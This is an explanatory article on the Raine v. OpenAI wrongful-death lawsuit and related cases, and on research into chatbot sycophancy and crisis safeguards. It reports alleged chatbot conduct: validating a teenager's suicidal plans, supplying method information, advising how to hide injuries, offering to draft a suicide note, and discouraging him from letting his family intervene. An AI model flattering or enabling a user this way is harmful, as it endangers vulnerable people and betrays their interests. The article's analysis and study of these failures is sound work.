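# Raine v. OpenAI: the 2025 wrongful-death lawsuit and chatbot sycophancy

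## The lawsuit and how it has proceeded

Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide, or is worried about someone who is, can call or text 988, the national suicide and crisis lifeline, at any hour. People in other countries can contact local emergency services or a national helpline.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after about seven months of regular conversation with ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the San Francisco company OpenAI. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had released in May 2024. Adam's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed *Raine v. OpenAI* on 26 August 2025 in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court. They argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to hold people's attention by validating whatever they said, and that this design contributed to their son's death. Researchers use the term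 sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user even when accuracy or the user's interests call for something else.

OpenAI denies liability. No court has ruled on the facts, so the following account of Adam's conversations with the chatbot is his parents' allegation.

### What the parents allege happened

According to *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025), Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024, asking about geometry, chemical formulas, the Hundred Years' War and Spanish verbs. He also used it to work through the driving rules for teenagers and asked which degree a future doctor should take. By November he was writing to it about music, jiu-jitsu and Japanese comics. In late autumn he began writing about his feelings. He said that he was lonely and anxious, and that he had felt nothing when his dog and his grandmother died. In December he wrote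 that he found the thought of suicide calming. The parents say ChatGPT offered sympathy and told him that many anxious people feel the same, when a trusted adult would have urged him to get help.

According to Adam's parents, ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods from January 2025, sometimes alongside crisis resources. In March he uploaded photographs of injuries from earlier attempts, and the conversation continued. In the last week of his life, ChatGPT offered to draft a suicide note for him. He died a few hours after his final exchange with it.

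A few lines from the logs have become central to the case. When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied, "Your brother might love you," but said his brother knew only the side of Adam that Adam let him see. The reply ended, "Still listening. Still your friend." Another time, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so somebody would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to leave it there and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

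The second exchange is probably more damaging to OpenAI because Adam was describing a way for his family to step in, and ChatGPT steered him away from it. However, the parents' lawyers picked these lines out of thousands of chats, and a jury would read them alongside the rest.

### The defendants, the seven claims and the relief

The Raines sued three OpenAI entities: the nonprofit parent, the subsidiary that develops and sells ChatGPT, and the subsidiary that owns the underlying technology. They also sued Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally, alleging that he brought forward the launch of GPT-4o over the objections of safety staff. Ten employees and ten investors are also defendants, listed under placeholder names until the parents can identify them.

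The parents plead seven causes of action. The first four are claims of design defect and failure to warn, each brought under both strict liability and negligence. A design defect means that the product's design made it unsafe, and the failure-to-warn claims concern dangers that OpenAI knew of or could have known of. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product is liable for the harm even if it took care. Under negligence, the parents have to show that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would have.

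In their more concrete negligence claims, the parents argue that a reasonable company would have tested GPT-4o thoroughly before launch, made it cut off conversations about suicide, checked users' ages and given parents some control. They say OpenAI also failed to warn families, who thought ChatGPT was a homework tool and could not see what their children wrote to it. They also argue that its crisis-line messages gave a false impression of safety while the chatbot kept the conversation going.

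The parents bring the fifth claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, against the companies but not Altman. That statute lets plaintiffs treat a violation of another law as an unlawful business practice. The parents cite the state's criminal ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide and its licensing rules for psychologists. Because the claim is civil, a win would bring restitution and court orders but no conviction. The claim also depends on a loss of money, in this case the small monthly fee for ChatGPT Plus, which Adam had paid since at least January 2025.

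The sixth claim, wrongful death, covers Matthew and Maria Raine's own losses: their son's love and company, the support he would have given them in later life, and the cost of the funeral. The seventh and last is a survival action, in which California law lets them bring the claims Adam could have brought had he lived, including for his suffering before he died.

The parents seek punitive damages only through the claims they bring on Adam's behalf, not through their own. To win those damages, they would have to prove something worse than carelessness. They allege that OpenAI acted "with conscious disregard" for the safety of minors.

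They put no figure on the damages and leave the amount to trial. They also want an injunction, a court order that would require OpenAI to:

- verify the age of ChatGPT users;
- obtain parental consent for minors, and give their parents controls;
- end a conversation automatically when self-harm or suicide methods come up;
- alert parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts;
- refuse questions about methods in a way that no user can circumvent;
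- display clear warnings about psychological dependency;
- stop marketing ChatGPT to minors without safety disclosures;
- submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

In the fifth claim, the parents also ask for the deletion of models and training data built from conversations with Adam and other minors without proper safeguards, along with anything derived from them. This demand does not appear in the formal list at the end of the complaint. Read literally, it could cover much more than GPT-4o, and it would be the hardest demand for a court to supervise.

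### From one case to a coordinated proceeding

In October 2025 the parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*. They still allege that OpenAI rushed testing, but now focus on the claim that it deliberately removed safeguards by changing its models' instructions in May 2024 and February 2025. They allege that after the second change Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

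The new emphasis supports the demand for punitive damages, which are easier to justify against a company that chose to remove a protection than against one that rushed its testing. The usage figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they show only that usage rose around the time of the change, and a teenager in a worsening crisis might have written more anyway.

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025, denying that it had caused the death. Earlier that month, two groups of plaintiffs' lawyers, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, had filed seven other suits in California on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs mainly allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". The same lawyers then petitioned to have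 a single judge hear their seven cases and the Raines'.

California courts can coordinate lawsuits from different counties that share questions of fact or law, while each family keeps its own case. Judge Stephen Murphy heard the petition for coordination on 30 January 2026 and granted it on 3 February. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists twelve cases, the original eight and four later ones. The coordinated proceeding is JCCP No. 5431, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the cases came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties.

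The authoritative count is the twelve cases in Murphy's order, but press counts differ. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gave thirteen, probably including a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton that the petitioners had listed on a spreadsheet for the court but Murphy left out for lack of proper notice. In March, Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) reported an initial batch of ten.

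The petitioners argued mostly on grounds of efficiency. All the cases involved the same defendants and the same version of the same product, and OpenAI would presumably raise the same defences each time. Appeal courts had said very little about harm from chatbots, so separate judges might well reach contradictory rulings. The petitioners' description of GPT-4o's alleged design features repeats the Raines' complaint nearly word for word, which suggests how far that complaint had become the template.

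OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines opposed it, and so did First County Bank, which is suing for the estate of a Connecticut woman, Suzanne Adams. Murphy did not set out their reasons, but it is easy to see what the Raines stood to lose. Theirs was the oldest of the twelve cases and OpenAI had already answered it. Now it had to wait for the others. Murphy stayed all twelve until a trial judge took over, and during the stay nobody could file motions over the exchange of evidence or challenge the pleadings. (A challenge to the pleadings is an argument that a claim fails in law even if every fact alleged in it is true. It is usually a defendant's first chance to end a case.)

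The trial judge is Ethan Schulman, also of San Francisco Superior Court. In August 2026 he approved a leadership structure that the plaintiffs' lawyers had jointly proposed, with four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a steering committee of six. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Schulman still told the lawyers to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would restructure the team if they did not. His warning followed an earlier division among them. The Tech Justice Law Project and the firm Edelson PC had both signed the Raines' original complaint, but only Edelson remained by the amended complaint, and a few weeks later the two groups were on opposite sides of the coordination petition.

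### The later lawsuits

The suits that followed the Raines' have not been limited to suicide. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, 83, sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reported the estate's claim that ChatGPT had intensified the paranoid delusions of Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and then himself.

Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court over his death. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause that case in favour of the state proceeding in San Francisco. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that he found "substantial doubt" that the state cases would resolve everything in the federal case. A federal court could therefore rule on similar claims first.

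Later that month, families of people killed and injured in a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven more suits in federal court. Like the Raines, they call ChatGPT defective. But according to Michigan Public (2026), their main grievance is that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not report her to the authorities. Unlike the Raines' claim, which is about protecting the user, this one is about a duty to protect others from a user.

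Other cases concern medical and drug advice. In May the parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose, sued in San Francisco. They allege that GPT-4o acted as his "drug coach", according to the Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). In late October the parents of a Chinese national with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for her to come off the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Plaintiffs also kept filing suicide cases, including one by a Canadian mother, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*.

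State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews the complaints and identifies deception as the main charge. The states allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and build dependency. The states may have an easier case than the Raines because they do not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. A proposed federal class action, filed on 13 October, is about the collection of children's data.

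Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four private suits in San Francisco that same week, though the group's own announcement (Tech Justice Law, 2026) lists three. The group expects the suits to join the coordinated proceeding. One of them closely resembles the Raine case. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias wrote about suicide. Mathias died about eight months after the Raines had asked a court to order that such conversations end automatically and that parents be alerted, so his case will test ChatGPT as it stood after OpenAI had notice of the Raines' claims.

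The number of suits is poor evidence that the allegations are true, because a few organisations have filed many of them. Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel had brought a dozen before October. But the number raises the stakes for OpenAI, since a ruling in San Francisco on a question of law the suits share would now affect far more than one family.

On 1 December 2026, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated cases before Schulman at 33. No trial date or ruling on the pleadings was publicly known by then, and whether ChatGPT is legally a product, as the strict-liability claims require, was still in dispute. A private settlement is harder to rule out, because parties often keep them confidential, but KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, presented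 the families' litigation as ongoing.

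## Sycophancy and the design features the complaint blames

In the original complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam's parents call GPT-4o sycophantic. They also blame its human-like manner, its memory of earlier chats and its prompts to keep talking, and they treat its answers to dangerous questions as a product of the same design. Fixing one of these would not necessarily fix the others. A model trained not to flatter people might still answer a question it should refuse, and an impersonal chatbot with no memory of earlier chats could still agree with everything a user wrote.

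### What counts as sycophancy

Agreeing with people is not sycophantic if they are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only "inappropriate agreement" as sycophancy, such as endorsing a claim that needed correcting.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider idea called social sycophancy, in which the model affirms the user's actions, outlook or self-image. For example, if a user writes that they think they did something wrong and the model replies that they did what was right for them, it has contradicted the user but still told them what they wanted to hear. This idea fits the Raine case better because the parents object mostly to how ChatGPT responded to Adam's feelings and plans, and much less to factual errors.

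Some of the exchanges they quote count as validation under any definition. When Adam said that life was meaningless, ChatGPT replied that the "mindset makes sense in its own dark way". In the last week of his life, he told ChatGPT when he intended to die, and it replied that this made "complete sense".

Other replies show the chatbot's human-like manner, imitating a friend's feelings without agreeing with anything. When Adam wrote that only ChatGPT knew about his earlier attempts, it thanked him for his trust and said this meant "more than you probably think". The parents make the same point about phrases such as "I understand", which they say blur the line between software and real care, especially for teenagers.

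ChatGPT also failed to refuse some requests. The most serious failure was providing information about suicide methods. In another case, Adam asked whether anyone would notice an injury from an attempt, and ChatGPT answered and suggested how to hide it. A model that didn't flatter users could have given the same answer, and changing the tone would not have made it safe.

The exchange about what Adam wanted to leave in his room is the hardest to classify. ChatGPT opposed him, which a model that simply agreed with its users would not have done. Minutes earlier, after he described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT had said it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her. That remark might count as taking his side, but the reply about his room does not. The reply is probably better evidence that ChatGPT had taken on the role of sole confidant than that it was sycophantic.

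OpenAI turned ChatGPT's memory feature on by default and Adam left it on, so the chatbot could carry details about him from one conversation to the next. His parents allege that ChatGPT built up a psychological profile of him and used it to keep him engaged.

### How training on human preferences can produce it

A chatbot starts out as a model that predicts text. Its developer then asks people to pick the better of two answers, and trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to give answers that the preference model scores highly. If the raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the chatbot learns to agree with users.

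The lean can be small and still matter a great deal. Here is an invented example. A user sends a message, and there are two possible answers, one that validates the user and one that pushes back. Raters prefer the validating answer 60% of the time. Preference models commonly treat the gap between two scores as the logarithm of the odds that one answer beats the other:

reward gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405

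The developer now trains the chatbot to score highly, with a penalty for drifting away from its original behaviour. Under that rule, the ideal result is to multiply the original odds by e raised to the power of the gap divided by the penalty weight. Say the weight is 0.1 and the chatbot used to give the two answers equally often:

new odds = 1 × e^(0.405 / 0.1) ≈ 57 to 1, or about 98 to 2

With a weight of 1, the chatbot would give the validating answer 60% of the time, as often as the raters would choose it. The raters' mild preference determines which answer the chatbot favours, and strong optimisation can make it give that answer almost every time.

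The classic evidence that raters lean this way is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023). The paper begins by showing that five assistants of the time, including GPT-4, were sycophantic. They praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and they often dropped correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

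Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause of sycophancy in 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. However, no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers optimised answers against a real preference model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Some sycophancy was also present before this stage of training, so human ratings cannot be the whole explanation.

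Newer work weakens the story further. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta reanalyzed the same ratings and found that the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative in 35.5% of pairs, less agreeable in 24.9%, and equally agreeable in the rest. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, close to the invented figure above. But this preference was often strongest where the user was right.

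The preference for agreeable answers also depended on who did the rating. For invalid moral and interpersonal claims, the researchers found that voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points. In a dataset from paid annotators in five countries, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button is more like Chatbot Arena, because in both cases people rate answers to their own questions.

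The same team trained a small open model using an AI judge in place of human raters. They picked 20 values likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and told the judge to reward either each value or its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the judge rewarded the values and 36.9% when it rewarded their opposites. This gap is much smaller than the 98 to 2 given by the arithmetic, because real training mixes many rewards and stops well short of the ideal result. The arithmetic can therefore indicate the direction of the effect, but not reliably its size.

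### The update of April 2025

OpenAI has admitted to sycophancy in only one update to GPT-4o, which it began releasing on 24 April 2025, thirteen days after Adam died, and finished releasing the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong. They changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

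The update combined several changes that had each looked good alone, including updates to memory and a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The clicks had probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

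None of the checks before release measured sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, as one would expect if the model flattered them. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later said this was "the wrong call".

The Raines quote OpenAI as admitting that GPT-4o's responses were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The phrase comes from OpenAI's 29 April post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the sentence before it limits the admission with the words "in this update", which the Raines leave out. The full passage is about a version that Adam never used. OpenAI described the version it went back to as more balanced, and Adam was probably using that version when he died.

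The two posts still help the Raines, but only indirectly. If OpenAI's main reward signal was limiting sycophancy, something else in the training was already encouraging it. OpenAI also wrote that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Since it had no release test for sycophancy in April, it presumably had none for the versions Adam used either. This suggests that the company knew of the risk but did not routinely measure it, though it does not show how sycophantic those earlier versions were. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year, so a fair test would have to use the versions running between September 2024 and April 2025.

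### Whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT for time spent

The parents also allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make sessions as long as possible. OpenAI denies this. In August 2025 it said it did not aim to hold people's attention and did not measure success by time spent or clicks.

The most direct proof against OpenAI would be a reward signal that favoured longer conversations or more frequent visits. Launch records could also be damning if they showed that OpenAI chose a version of the model because people spent more time with it, or rejected a less flattering one because they spent less. The Raines would have to obtain this evidence from OpenAI through pretrial discovery.

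The factors OpenAI lists for rewarding answers include whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them, but not how much time users spend. However, when OpenAI tests a new version on a small number of users, it looks at "usage patterns" as well as ratings, and it does not explain which patterns or how much they count.

The Raines infer that OpenAI wanted longer sessions partly from the chats, in which ChatGPT kept adding lines such as "I'm here if you want to talk more". This is weak evidence, because a helpline volunteer might say the same thing, and a model trained only to produce responses that raters like could learn to add such lines even if no one at OpenAI cared about session length.

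Researchers have not established that optimising chatbots for engagement causes harm. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the possible causes and notes that the makers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, explicitly optimised for it, but presents the link to harm as a hypothesis for others to test. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* likewise separates the risks that researchers have observed from those they infer from commercial incentives.

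Validation may also lengthen conversations whether or not anyone intends it to. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, cites an analysis of chat logs by Moore and colleagues in which users tended to keep talking after a chatbot endorsed their delusions. This is a correlation, and people deeper in a delusion may simply talk for longer. If the effect is real, though, OpenAI could have built an engaging product just by rewarding answers that people liked.

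### What the experiments found

The best-known measurements of how often chatbots validate their users come from Cheng and colleagues, who tested 11 models from several companies. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did. The researchers also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had voted that the poster was in the wrong in all 2,000 cases, but the models told the poster otherwise in 51% of them.

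A third dataset contained 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible actions, some involving self-harm. The models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that clearly took a side. A typical model gave about 1,400 such replies, so most of its answers neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action.

They then ran two experiments on how this affects people. In one, 804 participants read about a conflict in which most people thought the narrator was wrong, followed by an AI reply that either sided with the narrator or did not. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the first experiment, where nobody had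 a personal stake.

Participants in both experiments also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. This gives a company a commercial reason to keep sycophancy even if it isn't trying to maximise time spent. In the first experiment the researchers varied the human-like style separately, and the effect of sycophancy persisted across styles, which is a good reason to treat the two features separately. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and the 50% figure became 49%.

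None of these results measure suicide risk. Cheng and colleagues kept the live conversations to fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing anyone. They recorded what people said they would do right after a single chat, whereas Adam talked to ChatGPT for months. The results make it more plausible that validation can shift how someone sees their own situation, but a half-point difference on a question about apologising cannot show what caused a death.

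On memory, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message that invited inappropriate agreement, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the user. A matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from almost nothing for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 points for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model Adam used. A profile of someone else made little difference. This supports the parents' claim that memory can make a model more sycophantic, although the users were synthetic and the profile came right before the question, where its effect is strongest. OpenAI has conceded that memory worsens sycophancy in some cases but says it has no evidence of a broad effect.

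*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), is the study closest to the Raines' account of long, worsening conversations. It covered 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which an AI model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, grandiose or psychotic ideas, or pseudoscience. Half used GPT-4o and half its successor, GPT-5. Research assistants graded every reply for behaviours such as flattery, escalation and reinforcing a delusion. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much of this bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5, though GPT-5 was still sycophantic almost once per turn.

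The comparison helps the Raines in one respect, because it suggests that OpenAI was able to build a less harmful chatbot within months. But it has serious gaps as evidence about Adam's own conversations. Suicide was not among the themes, a machine played the user, and the researchers could not test memory. The two human graders agreed only moderately. GPT-4o also behaved about twice as badly when the team reached it through OpenAI's interface for software developers, which is how most researchers test models. Results from one setting may therefore be a poor guide to the other, and the versions available to the team were not necessarily the ones Adam had used.

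One study, *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (Roine, Refsum and Rettberg, 2026), does use the Raine chats themselves. The three narrative scholars read the excerpts in the complaint much as a critic would read a novel. They argue that chatbots cast the user and themselves in familiar stories and then affirm the user at every step. In Adam's case, the story was about a misunderstood young man with one loyal friend. This explains the exchange about his room better than sycophancy does, because the only character who understands the hero has no place in the plot once the family finds out.

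Roine and colleagues also say that this style of narration serves to maximise engagement, but close reading cannot establish what OpenAI trained the model to do. They explain that the style arises because the model predicts likely words from the conversation so far, which could happen even if OpenAI had not aimed to maximise engagement. They acknowledge that lawyers chose the excerpts to build a case, and they take no position on whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

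## Crisis safeguards before and after the lawsuit

Sycophancy might explain ChatGPT's tone with Adam, but OpenAI also had written rules for conversations about suicide. The Raines allege that these rules made ChatGPT refuse to discuss suicide until OpenAI changed them. The relevant passages are public and support only part of the allegation.

### Three versions of the rules

In 2022 OpenAI wrote guidelines for the people who rated ChatGPT's answers during training. It released part of them in February 2023 with *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023) reported that the guidelines were dated July 2022 and that OpenAI updated them that December. ChatGPT was to refuse requests for "inappropriate content" with an answer such as "I can't answer that". One category was content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm.

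In the *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines read this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the wording is narrower. It would probably cover a request for methods, but someone who writes that they feel hopeless is not requesting content. OpenAI had released only the guidelines on political and controversial topics, so the raters may have had other instructions about users in distress. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI says it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. If so, the flat refusal the Raines describe was gone a year before GPT-4o. But OpenAI published that account on the day the Raines sued, and only its training records could confirm it.

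On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI published the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024), a document on how its models should behave. Under the draft, ChatGPT should let people with mental health problems "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. It should not "change or quit the conversation". The Raines quote this passage accurately but leave out the next sentence, which refers to a separate rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm. The example under that rule is a question about suicide methods, which ChatGPT should refuse to answer.

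The Raines call the ban and the instruction to stay in the conversation an "unresolvable contradiction". As written, the two are compatible, because ChatGPT can refuse a question and keep talking to the person who asked it. The ban was also a rule that users could not override, so it ranked above staying in the conversation, which was a default they could change. OpenAI said it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", though parts came from older training documents. The draft's publication date therefore does not show that it changed how GPT-4o behaved at launch.

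The Raines are right that the 12 February revision of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) no longer put self-harm under disallowed content. OpenAI moved it to a section headed "Take extra care in risky situations". That section repeated the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm, which users still could not override, so the Raines are wrong to say that it merely told ChatGPT to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm". Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI strengthened the instruction to stay by telling ChatGPT "never" to change or quit the conversation.

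The Raines argue that ChatGPT followed the February text closely when it acknowledged Adam's feelings, reassured him and kept him talking. The manner of its replies does match, but the same text also barred ChatGPT from normalising harmful behaviour or enabling self-harm, and its offer to draft a suicide note is hard to reconcile with that ban. The chats are better evidence that GPT-4o broke OpenAI's rules than that it obeyed them. This weakens the claim that OpenAI deliberately removed the protection, but does not explain why the company's product broke such an important rule.

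### Whether a chatbot should refuse or keep talking

The Raines want ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm. They cite an open letter of 17 September 2025, in which a group of clinicians recommended an immediate, fixed response to any expression of suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT would say that it is not human and cannot give the support needed, then direct the user to someone they trust or to 988. This is stricter than OpenAI's approach, but the part the Raines quote does not call for ending the conversation.

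OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians on its own approach, which keeps the conversation going while steering the person towards help. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it reports that experts rating the same replies agreed on whether they were desirable only 71–77% of the time. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, cite a study by Jafari and colleagues in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly. Some put safety first, while others gave more weight to engagement or cultural context. (Engagement here is a clinical aim, keeping a distressed person talking, and not a commercial one.)

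Ending the chat could leave someone alone in a crisis and might teach them not to mention suicide next time. Continuing it exposes them to a system that may become less safe the longer they talk. Clinicians can reasonably disagree about which risk is greater, but that disagreement is about how to respond to people who disclose distress. It doesn't excuse OpenAI for answering questions about suicide methods, which its own rules prohibited.

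### Detecting a crisis and acting on it

OpenAI runs a moderation classifier alongside ChatGPT that scores messages and images for the probability that they contain content such as self-harm. The Raines allege that it flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats for self-harm, with 181 scoring above 50% and 23 above 90%. The weekly number of flagged messages rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April 2025. The family says that OpenAI never stopped a conversation.

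Someone has to decide what score triggers a response and what the response is, such as blocking an answer, showing a helpline, or sending the chat to a human reviewer. By August 2025, OpenAI had human reviewers for users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and the reviewers could refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy.

There is a real difficulty with acting on every flag. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 150 people in every 100,000. The Raines cite a claimed accuracy of up to 99.8% for the classifier. Suppose it judged 99.8% of people correctly, whether or not they were in crisis:

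correct alarms = 150 × 0.998 ≈ 150

false alarms = 99,850 × 0.002 ≈ 200

More than half of the alarms would be false, which is a good reason not to call the police over a single message. But hundreds of flags on one account are very unlikely to be chance errors, so the false alarm rate is a poor reason to do nothing about them. The Raines' best point is therefore about the pattern over several months, if OpenAI's records confirm their figures.

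The last photograph Adam sent allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk. If so, the system failed to detect the risk, and stricter rules for handling high scores would not have helped. But ChatGPT's reply, as his parents quote it, suggests that the chatbot had recognized what the photograph meant. OpenAI conceded in August 2025 that its classifiers sometimes underestimate the severity of content.

The Raines also count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. These counts do not separate encouragement from warnings. Every referral to a suicide helpline could add to ChatGPT's total, and chatbots tend to write far more than their users do. The ratio does not mean much until someone reads and classifies the 1,275 mentions. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times.

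### Safeguards in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", a problem known as safeguard degradation. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

The Raines treat the statement as proof that OpenAI knew of a dangerous flaw and kept selling the product. They also call the explanation a "distraction" from the removal of the refusal rule, because ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. The two positions are compatible but concern different failures, since degradation over a long chat cannot explain a failure in the first exchange.

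The Raines support the first position with test scores from the system card for GPT-5, a report OpenAI published with that model in August 2025. GPT-4o had scored 100% on a test of whether it avoided giving self-harm instructions, but 73.5% on a newer one. The Raines attribute the lower score to conversation length, because the older test used single prompts and the newer one used whole conversations.

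The tests differed in more than length. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which reports the same scores, describes the newer conversations as "highly multi-turn" and "less straightforward". OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card also calls the newer set more challenging. Harder questions could therefore explain some of the 26.5-point fall. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher would have to put the same request to the model early in one conversation and late in another. The scores do show that a perfect result on the old test did not guarantee safety in realistic use.

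Peart and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on a related problem. They wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks that included five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In one version the user revealed all five signs in a single message at the end, and in the other the user revealed them over the course of the conversation. Both versions were the same length. Three mental health support workers had set the standard for a good response.

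GPT-5.5 was one of four models that met the standard in 26–59% of conversations when the signs appeared together, but in only 3–6% when they were spread out. Two Claude models, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, met it in 59–87% of conversations with the signs spread out, so the problem is not inherent to chatbots. The scenarios did not involve explicit suicidal plans, while Adam's messages were often explicit, so the result is more relevant to the early months, when he was writing about loneliness and loss, than to the last weeks.

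### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had planned to write about its safeguards after its next major update, but published its August post early because of what it called "recent heartbreaking cases". The post did not name Adam. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month and said it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

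OpenAI released the parental controls on 29 September 2025. Parents can link their account to their child's, but by default they cannot read the chats. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), parents may get an alert if its software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. The Raines objected that the controls did not alert parents when a child discussed suicide. This overlooks the alerts, although discussing suicide does not automatically trigger one. They also cited a Washington Post reporter who got around the controls within minutes. Their more basic objection is that the controls are optional, and a parent who thinks ChatGPT is a homework tool has little reason to turn them on.

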